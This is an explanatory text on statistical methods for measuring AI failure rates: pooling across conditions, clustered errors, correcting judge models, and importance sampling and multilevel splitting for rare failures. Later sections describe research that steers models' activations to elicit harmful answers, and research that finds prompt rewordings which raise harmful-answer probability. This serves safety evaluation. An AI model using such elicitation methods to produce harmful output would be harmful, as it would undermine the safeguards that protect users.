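The evaluator first works out how much the results should vary by chance. A single case has a variance σ² of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so a condition with 25 cases has a standard error of √(0.09/25), or 6.0 percentage points.

If the observed failure rates of those conditions have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with the 6.0 points expected from chance alone, chance does not explain all of the variation. The variances from chance and from true differences add, so the true failure rates have a variance of about 7.8² − 6.0² ≈ 25 and a standard deviation, τ, of about 5 points.

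Each condition's observed rate *Z*, based on *n* cases, then goes into the formula

$$\text{pooled estimate}=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,(Z-\mu)$$

The fraction is the weight on the condition's own result. For hail it is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.009) = 0.22, so the estimate keeps only 22% of the distance between 40% and the mean:

| Condition | Cases | Observed failure rate | Weight on own result | Pooled estimate |
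|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hail | 10 | 40% | 0.22 | 16.5% |
| Fog | 25 | 20% | 0.41 | 14.1% |
| Rain | 400 | 15% | 0.92 | 14.6% |

Fog looks worse than rain in the raw results but slightly better after pooling, because 25 cases are weak evidence that fog differs much from the average. If the assumptions hold, pooling reduces the typical error for a condition with 25 cases from 6.0 points to 3.8. In the opening example, where the system performs equally well in all conditions, the estimate of τ would usually be small or zero, so pooling would move every condition's estimate to nearly the same value and the false weak spot would mostly disappear.

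### Borrowing from conditions that share a feature

Hail at night may have more in common with hail by day than with the average of all weather. *Structured regression*, which Herlihy and colleagues introduced for combinations of demographic attributes, makes use of such similarities. It predicts the result of each group *a* from a list of features φ, such as the patients' age band, race and gender, plus one feature that is unique to the group. The fit chooses the coefficients θ to minimise

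$$\sum_a\frac{(\theta_0+\boldsymbol\theta\cdot\boldsymbol\phi^a-Z_a)^2}{\sigma_a^2}+\lambda\lVert\boldsymbol\theta\rVert_1$$

The first part is the squared distance from the observed results, with less weight on groups whose results have a large variance. The second part penalises large coefficients. With λ = 0, the method returns the raw results, and with a very large λ it gives every group the same estimate. Cross-validation picks a value in between by testing each setting on data left out of the fit.

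The diabetes test used hospital records from 1998 to 2008. The researchers trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its results on 73,988 admissions as the truth. They then drew test sets of 5,000 and used them to estimate six metrics for all 32 groups. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. But simpler shrinkage towards an overall mean did about as well, so much of the gain seems to come from pooling data across groups rather than from the features.

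The regression can also test whether a combination of conditions is worse than the individual conditions suggest. The evaluator fits one model with separate effects for, say, fog and darkness, and a second that adds an effect for the two together. If the second fits significantly better, foggy nights are harder for the system than the separate effects of fog and darkness predict. An insignificant result may just mean there were too few cases. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in the share of returning patients that the model missed, and they attributed this to small samples rather than equal performance.

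*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach with a Bayesian prior. For groups defined by sex and age, the prior treats each true error rate as a default value plus four random effects: one shared by everyone, one for the sex, one for the age band and one for the particular combination. The sizes of these effects determine how much each group's estimate draws on data from related groups. SureMap sets the sizes using *Stein's unbiased risk estimate*, a formula that estimates an estimator's squared error from the observed data alone, provided the chance errors are normally distributed with known variance. This requires no held-out data, which matters when data is scarce.

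SureMap can also borrow from other users of the same model. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system could use summary results from other hospitals, without seeing their patients' records. The researchers tried both versions on five datasets:

| Dataset | What the AI model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predicted where patients went after hospital | More accurate than all competing methods |
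| Adult | Llama 3 70B guessed whether people earned over $50,000 | More accurate than all competing methods |
| Common Voice | Whisper transcribed speech | About equal to simple shrinkage |
| State-level census data, 50 states and territories | Predicted income over $50,000, after training on California | Error typically halved compared with raw results |
| Common Voice in 20 clusters | Whisper transcribed speech | Error 2 to 3.5 times lower than for raw results in every cluster |

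The last two rows use the version that borrows across users, and the halving applies to tests on a tenth of the census data. Borrowing made the estimates worse in two of the 50 states and territories. With data from just one other user, this version beat the methods that don't borrow from other users. Most of the benefit came from the shared effect and the effects of single attributes, so a simple prior would often be enough. The researchers left out groups with fewer than 40 samples because they could not establish the true values, so the tests provide little evidence about groups that are tiny even in the full data.

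A newer approach comes from *small area estimation*, the branch of survey statistics that produces figures for districts with few respondents. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts it to AI evaluation. The basic version shrinks results across all groups. An extension uses a hierarchy, so that the estimate for a narrow category of tasks would draw most on data from the broader category that contains it. The workflow also includes a validation step that can compare smoothed estimates with raw ones. This is useful because pooling does not help on every dataset, and an evaluator would otherwise have to assume that it does.

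### When one condition really is exceptional

The pooled estimate of 16.5% could be badly wrong if hail affects the system differently from other weather. For example, if hail cracks the cover of a sensor, the true failure rate might be 40% of drives. The pooled 95% range, about 8% to 25%, would exclude that rate, while the Clopper-Pearson interval from the ten hail drives alone, 12% to 74%, would include it. The pooled range is so narrow because the formula assumes that true failure rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, which would put 40% six standard deviations above the mean.

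In 1961, James and Stein proved that for three or more normal averages a shrinkage estimator always has a lower expected *total* squared error than the raw averages. The proof doesn't guarantee a better estimate for any one condition, and estimates for exceptional conditions are the most likely to lose accuracy. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes the related point that optimising average prediction can conceal errors in a small subgroup. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards finding less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. Herlihy and colleagues applied structured regression to five commercial speech recognisers, which moved the highest estimated error rate, for Black men, and the lowest, for white women, towards the mean.

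More data corrects the error slowly. If the failure rate in hail stayed at 40%, the pooled estimate would be 27% after 50 drives and 38% after 400. An evaluator should therefore publish the raw count next to every pooled estimate and treat a large gap between the two as a reason to collect more cases. Pooled estimates are good for ranking conditions and deciding which to investigate next, but they are a poor basis for declaring a particular condition safe, because when a condition has few cases, most of the evidence behind its estimate comes from other conditions.

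### Three possible outcomes for each condition

A claim about one condition is better supported when it rests on that condition's own cases, but a few cases are often too few to show whether the claim is true. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses the term "no-power zone" for groups too small for the data to reject the hypothesis of fair treatment. Ferrara tests large groups with a normal approximation and small ones with Bayesian inference, and reports the smallest disparity detectable at each group's size. Fixed cut-offs, by contrast, often flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

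Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, build this third answer into a test for LiDAR, a sensor that maps a car's surroundings with laser pulses. Their software detects cars and discards any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The performance target is a limit, α, on the share of wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames (single scans by the sensor). Engineers choose the threshold using data from one condition, such as clear weather, and the test checks whether the target is still met with the same threshold in another, such as rain. It computes a confidence interval from *L* to *U* for the share of wrong detections in the new condition:

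| Outcome | Rule | Example with a limit of 10% | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | *U* ≤ α | 3% to 8% | Use the threshold, if enough real cars still get through |
| Not applicable | *L* > α | 12% to 20% | Choose a new threshold, or restrict where the vehicle may drive |
| Not determined | *L* ≤ α < *U* | 6% to 15% | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

The interval has an error probability of δ, split equally between its two sides. For any true value, only one of the two definite outcomes can be wrong, so the chance of a wrong definite outcome is at most δ/2, or 2.5% for a 95% interval. This limit applies to each condition separately, so Patel and Jung say that a safety argument that relies on several outcomes has to divide δ by the number of outcomes.

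Suppose a company tests 20 conditions at δ = 5% and allows driving in whichever ones pass. If the system slightly misses the target in all 20, the chance that at least one passes wrongly can be as high as 40%. Dividing δ by 20, to 0.25% per condition, reduces that chance to at most 2.5%, but requires moderately more data. With a limit of 1%, a condition needs at least 368 independent units without a wrong detection to pass at the original δ, and at least 666 at the smaller one.

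The division is unnecessary if the company commits in advance to claiming that the target holds in all 20 conditions, and to doing so only if all 20 pass. It would then make a false claim only if a condition that misses the target passed by luck, so the probability of a false claim is still at most 2.5%, however many conditions there are. The company loses this protection if it drops a condition that did not pass and makes the claim for the rest.

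Patel and Jung ran the test on two public collections of driving data, KITTI and nuScenes, for changes in distance, weather and dataset. In one example, they chose a threshold in clear weather to keep wrong detections to at most 10% of those accepted. The average share of wrong detections was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. AUROC, here the probability that a wrong detection gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, did not reflect this increase, rising slightly from 0.844 to 0.856. The uncertainty scores separated wrong detections from correct ones as well in rain as in clear weather, but more of the detections in rain were wrong. Thresholds that passed at the stricter limit of 1% accepted at most 29% of the correct detections.

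These results treat every frame as an independent case, which made 168 of 240 outcomes definite. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. When the researchers counted whole recorded sequences instead, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were definite, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit. Rain could not pass, because each test contained only 9 to 12 rainy sequences and even a 10% limit requires at least 36 without a wrong detection. Engineers can calculate this minimum before recording and then oversample rain to reach it.

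## Correcting for related cases and scoring errors

A large test can contain little information because its cases are related, like the neighbouring frames in Patel and Jung's driving test, or because whoever scores the outputs makes mistakes.

### The design effect

Evaluators often enlarge a small set of adverse prompts by writing variants. Suppose they have 50 templates and write 20 variants of each, changing names and places but not the request. As with paraphrases, a system tends to succeed or fail on variants of the same template together. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same template. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

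If each outcome has a variance of σ², the sum of the *m* outcomes from one template contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

For independent outcomes, the variance would be just *m*σ². The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.3,

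$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{1000}{1+19\times0.3}\approx149$$

An interval that treats the 1,000 prompts as independent is therefore too narrow by a factor of √6.7, or 2.6.

| Templates | Variants of each | Prompts | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even an unlimited number of variants of the same 50 templates is worth at most 50/0.3, or 167, independent prompts.

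If none of the 1,000 prompts produces a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for 1,000 independent cases and 2% for 149. But ρ can't be estimated from a test with no failures. The cautious choice is to assume that variants of a template always give the same result and count only the 50 templates, which gives an upper limit of 5.8%.

When a test does contain failures, the evaluator can calculate a *clustered standard error* without estimating ρ separately. If *x* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *g* runs over the templates, it is

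$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\Bigl(\sum_{i\in g}(x_i-\hat p)\Bigr)^2}$$

If variants in a cluster tend to fail together, their deviations from the average add up before squaring; otherwise they mostly cancel. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this method for language model tests, many of which include several questions about one passage or one question translated into many languages. The method needs a fair number of clusters, so for small tests Bowyer and colleagues instead use a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

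### More queries or more outputs per query

Repeated outputs for one query also form a cluster. With *N* queries and *k* outputs for each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of queries, from prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of the outputs. Sampling more outputs per query reduces only the prediction noise, while adding queries reduces both.

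Suppose that a model fails on 10% of outputs and that ρ, the correlation between outputs for the same query, is 0.5. One output for each of 200 queries gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Five outputs per query, or 1,000 in total, reduce it to 1.6 points, and a hundred per query reduce it to 1.5. One output for each of 1,000 different queries would give 0.9 points. Repetition is still worthwhile when adverse queries are scarce, but outputs beyond the first few per query reduce the error very little.

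The job-search company Indeed compared ways of computing intervals for such data in a simulation, which it described on its engineering blog. The best was the *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole queries, each with all its outputs, and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval. With 200 queries and five outputs each, this interval contained the true accuracy in 95.2% of trials. Intervals based on the most common of the five answers never contained the true accuracy, because a majority vote is right more often than a single answer. The cluster bootstrap's intervals were less than half as wide as those from one output per query, but ρ was only about 0.025 in the simulation, while Indeed's estimates of ρ on real exam questions ranged from about 0 to 0.9. The cluster bootstrap can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters, and its interval has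 zero width if there are no failures.

### This benchmark, or questions like it

Whether differences between questions count as chance variation depends on what the questions represent. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to adjust depends on how researchers sampled their cases or designed their experiment, and that correlated outcomes alone aren't enough reason to do it. An evaluator who picked 50 templates from the many that attackers could use should cluster by template. If a product only sends prompts built from those 50, and the evaluator sampled variants of each, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty.

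Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make the same distinction for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), a report published by NIST, the US standards institute. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. If a model always gives the same answers, a single run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly but leaves its generalized accuracy uncertain. Adverse tests are nearly always meant to measure generalized accuracy.

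To estimate generalized accuracy, the report proposes *generalized linear mixed models*. In its simplest form, such a model says that

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=a_{\text{model}}+b_{\text{question}},\qquad b\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2)$$

where *a* reflects the language model's ability and *b* how easy the question is. Averaging over the distribution of *b* gives the expected accuracy on new questions. Like partial pooling across conditions, this approach gains precision by assuming a shape for the differences.

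Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √*n*, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, but repeated runs narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

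The method can also separate inconsistency in a model's answers to the same question from differences between questions. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one question to the next. The question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so inputs that people judge to be "hard" may not be hard for models. With very few failures, the estimates will depend more heavily on the assumed normal distribution of *b*.

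### When most flags are false alarms

So far we have assumed that each outcome is known with certainty. In large tests, a language model usually judges the outputs, and it misses some real failures and flags some acceptable outputs. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags.

Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of outputs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 acceptable outputs. Only about 8% of the flagged outputs are failures, as in the earlier example of a classifier for pregnancy reports, which had the same rates. The judge flags 1.09% of all outputs, about 11 times the true failure rate. If engineers halved the failure rate, the flagged share would fall only to 1.04%.

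The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. If *p* is the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the expected flagged share *r* is

$$r=sp+f(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) recovers the 0.1%. In practice, *s* and *f* are estimates too. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as

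$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

for *n* judged outputs and a calibration set of *m*₁ known failures and *m*₀ known acceptable outputs. With 100,000 judged outputs, 100 known failures and 1,000 known acceptable outputs, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points, more than three times the failure rate itself. The last term, for the false-positive rate, accounts for 99% of the variance. Judging ten million outputs would hardly change the result. The corrected failure rate would also come out negative about 40% of the time.

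This happened in an early Covid-19 survey. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. An early version of the study estimated the false-positive rate from 371 samples known to be negative, three of which had tested positive. The corrected prevalence is about 0.8%. But three in 371 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.3%, enough to explain every positive result. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed these data, and all but one of the intervals it computed included zero. The exception relied on a normal approximation, which is unreliable at low rates. The paper's exact method searches over the plausible values of *r*, *s* and *f* instead.

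### The floor on measurable rates

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a method from 2023, corrects the judge without estimating its two error rates. It needs human labels on a random sample of outputs, and subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its overall flagged share. A refinement, PPI++, also decides how much weight λ to give the judge:

$$\hat p=\bar x_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(r_{\text{all}}-r_{\text{labelled}})$$

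The first term is the failure rate in the human-labelled sample. The bracket is the share of all outputs that the judge flags minus the share it flags in the sample.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. For pass-or-fail scores, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be with the same random labels. Their formulas give the number of human labels needed to estimate the 0.1% failure rate to within ±50%, if the judge can score unlimited outputs:

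| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 190,000 |
| PPI | 150,000 |
| PPI++ | 14,000 |
| Human labels only | 15,000 |

The best correction saves about 7% of the labels, and the other two take at least ten times as many as ignoring the judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs, their condition gives:

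| Judge's accuracy | Failure rates at which the correction helps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% to 99.9% |

For rare failures, the judge's false-positive rate therefore has to be below the failure rate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human labels alone. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

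Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it works when failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI is biased in that case unless the evaluator reweights the labels. This advantage applies to adverse tests, which often use enriched calibration sets. However, enrichment adds known failures, and the example has too few acceptable outputs.

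*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package that automates these corrections. Its nine PPI-corrected tests kept their false-finding rates under control in about 3.7 million simulated trials. The package requires at least 15 labelled items. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 15 randomly chosen items would almost certainly include no failures, so measuring rare failures requires many more labelled items.

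The same floor applies to pass-or-fail safety decisions. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flagged share, then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in *s* and *f*. With the judge and calibration set from the example, showing that a system fails less than 0.2% of the time would require the judge to flag fewer than 0.66% of outputs. The judge flags 1% of outputs even when a system never fails, so practically no system could pass. Feng, Shen and colleagues claim in the abstract to control wrong approvals in finite samples, but their theorem guarantees the chosen error rate only up to additional error terms that shrink as the samples grow. They also warn that their approximation may be poor for rare failures.

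### Using one judge for two systems

Calibrating a judge on one system and applying the correction to the others saves labelling, but it can bias the comparison because the judge's error rates can differ between systems. Suppose systems A and B both fail on 0.1% of outputs, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of A's acceptable outputs and 1.2% of B's, perhaps because B writes longer answers. Applying A's correction to both would put B's estimated failure rate at 0.32%, about three times A's.

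*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this bias grows in proportion to 1/*J*, where *J* is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, its *J* was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for another. Sharing calibration across models in that subject could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler advises estimating *J* separately for each model, with an interval, before sharing any calibration, although this uses many of the labels that sharing would save.

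### Checking by hand

A judge that is too inaccurate to measure a failure rate can still help reviewers find failures. In the example, they could read all 1,089 flagged outputs and confirm the 90 real failures, leaving ten undetected among the 98,911 unflagged outputs. A random audit of 3,000 unflagged outputs would most likely find none of the ten. In that case, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 99 missed failures, so the failure rate in this batch would be between 0.09% and 0.19%. A random sample of 4,089 outputs would require the same number of labels, but it would be expected to contain about four failures, which gives a wider interval of 0.03% to 0.25%.

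Reviewing the flagged outputs also limits the effect of human error. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of acceptable outputs as failures, they would add about ten false failures to the 90 real ones among the flagged outputs. In a random sample of 15,000 outputs, the same reviewers would report about 150 false failures and 15 real ones.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) used this design to check the reference answers in a test of models that turn questions into database queries. Experts reviewed all 73 questions with a suspected faulty reference, plus a random sample of 40 from each of two unflagged groups, which had 130 and 305 questions. They estimated that between 12.2% and 22.8% of the references were faulty. Three quarters of the estimate's variance came from the group of 305, which nobody had examined before.

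A first audit can show which records to audit next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited an AI model's labels for a pilot sample of 350 LinkedIn records and found 62 misses and 8 false positives. Misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias (90% interval 58% to 99%), so the next records to audit were those the model had not flagged. A pilot can be too small to identify the main source of bias. In a synthetic check where misses caused 12% of the bias, auditing 400 records gave an estimate of 45%, with an interval from 12% to 80%.

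Reviewers have to apply the same rule as the judge. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges looked for any factual error in an answer, but the automatic labels recorded only whether the answer repeated one planted falsehood. A hand review of 25 apparent false positives found 22 real errors of other kinds, two wrong labels, one unclear case and no false alarms. Using those labels to correct the judge's count would have removed real failures from it.

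Evaluators can correct for related cases and a judge's errors in one calculation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers made similar points. The calibration set had 164 human-labelled pairs, and the judge was wrong on 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers with replacement, kept all the relevant pairs from each, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate), and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. The resulting interval reflects both the small number of papers and the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, but it assumes that those rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

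## Estimating failure rates too low to count

Even with a perfect judge, measuring a very low failure rate takes a very large number of outputs, because the relative precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures in the sample. A relative standard error (the standard error as a share of the rate) of 10% requires about 100 failures. That takes about 10 million outputs at a failure rate of one in 100,000, and 100 billion at one in a billion. Several methods need far fewer outputs. Some make failures more common in a controlled way and then correct for the increase, and others measure something common and extrapolate to something rare.

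The failure rate can be a single query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's output for that query is a failure. Only the outputs are random in this case. For a model that always gives the same output to the same input, the failure rate is the share of inputs that lead to a failure, so it depends on how the evaluator samples the inputs. The two kinds of rate are not comparable, even when their values are similar.

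### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which failures are common. It then weights each failure by the output's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

Here the outputs *x* come from the proposal *q*, *p*(*x*) is the output's probability under the original model, and *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it generates, and the product of these is the probability of the whole output. Anyone who can read both models' token probabilities can therefore calculate the weights.

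Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries and a proposal gives the same answer once in five. Each dangerous answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Among 1,000 samples from the proposal, about 200 will be dangerous, and the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct rate. Its relative standard error is about 6%. Reaching that precision with the original model would take 2.5 million outputs.

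The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single sample would be enough. Building this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate, but a proposal close to it needs few samples.

### A less safe copy of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful answers. They first showed how much a single answer per query can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models and collected 10,000 random answers to each. For comparison, they recorded each model's *greedy* answer, which it writes by always choosing the most probable next token.

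| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests beyond about 1,000 samples each. The last column is sensitive to judge errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a model that never failed.

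To avoid sampling on this scale, the researchers built a proposal from each model by *activation steering*, which changes the model's internal activations as it writes, making harmful answers more likely. Steering too strongly makes the estimate erratic because it produces answers that the original model would almost never write. They therefore mixed the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and could also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. They ran a pilot on 10% of the requests and chose the settings that gave the highest probability to the harmful answers it found, weighting each answer by its importance under the original model. They then used the same proposal for all requests to a given model.

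With 1,000 samples per request, most importance sampling estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. They also tested two models on harmless questions that invite flattery or made-up facts, with 20 questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarer behaviour.

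The comparison is least reliable at the lowest failure rates, where the method would be most useful. At a rate of one in 10,000, 10,000 plain samples contain one failure on average, so the reference value has a relative standard error of 100%. The researchers also excluded requests for which plain sampling found no failure. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 therefore stayed in the comparison only if it happened to produce a failure, which made its reference value at least ten times too high.

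The same study estimated how much a request's wording affects the probability of a harmful answer. A language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful answers after relatively few samples. Nobody can check the estimate of 5 in a trillion this way, because one failure would take about 200 billion samples. Even an accurate probability for one wording is a poor predictor of the probability for the next user's wording, and extrapolating from tested queries to unseen ones requires additional methods.

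### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. The evaluator needs a score that shows how close each case is to failure, and a series of thresholds *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, the last of which is the failure itself. The failure probability is then a product:

$$P(\text{failure})=P(L_1)\times P(L_2\mid L_1)\times\cdots\times P(L_K\mid L_{K-1})$$

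Five steps with a probability of 0.1 each multiply to a probability of one in 100,000. At each step, the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the cases and makes altered copies of them, discarding any copy that scores below the threshold, until the sample is full again. The *adaptive* version sets each threshold during the run, at the score that a tenth of the current cases reach.

With *N* independent cases per step, each step's estimate has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1*N*), or 9/*N*, and the variances of five steps add up to 45/*N*. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires 4,500 cases per step, or 22,500 in total, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. A rate of one in a billion requires nine steps of 8,100 cases, or 72,900 in total. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many cases for each added step.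 These figures assume independent cases. In a real run, copies of the same survivor resemble one another, so the estimate is less precise.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write an extremely long response or repeat itself endlessly. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's responses, so it works on commercial models. Text is hard to alter slightly because changing one word can have a large effect, so RareTrap represents each prompt as a list of 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns the list into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, freely available model, called the *surrogate*. Small changes to the numbers then produce related prompts.

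In an example run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a response counted as a failure if it had at least 20,000 tokens. Of the first 1,000 prompts, a tenth produced responses of at least 878 tokens. Among prompts that reached that length, a tenth reached 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of those reached 8,118. Of 1,000 prompts that reached 8,118, about 335 reached 20,000. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. Each group of 1,000 after the first included the 100 prompts that had reached the threshold in the previous group, so the run took 3,700 evaluations. If the cases were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to match it.

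Every RareTrap run reached its target failure across ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four settings where the researchers also used plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell inside the plain sample's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of failure rates in those comparisons. They also warn that ties can bias the estimates, for example when many responses have the same length.

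The larger problem is that each estimate applies only to the source of prompts used to measure it. For Nemotron Nano 9B, 0.93% of the prompts supplied by the surrogate led to an overlong response, compared with 54.5% of those supplied by the model's own vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say that such figures are suitable for comparing models on the same prompts but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. To estimate that rate, an evaluator would need a way to make small, realistic changes to real prompts.

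### Splitting half-written answers

When the query is fixed and the outputs are random, splitting can work on the answers as the model writes them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from molecular simulation. The original model writes every token, but at regular checkpoints the method makes extra copies of partial answers that look more likely to lead to the rare event and drops some of the others.

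Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look as if they may turn harmful. The method might continue 50 copies drawn from those two and 50 drawn from the other 98. The total weight of each group stays the same, so each copy in the suspicious group now has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and each copy in the other group has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. After the last token, the estimate is the total weight of the answers that failed. This estimate is correct on average however the method groups the answers, but a bad grouping makes it less precise.

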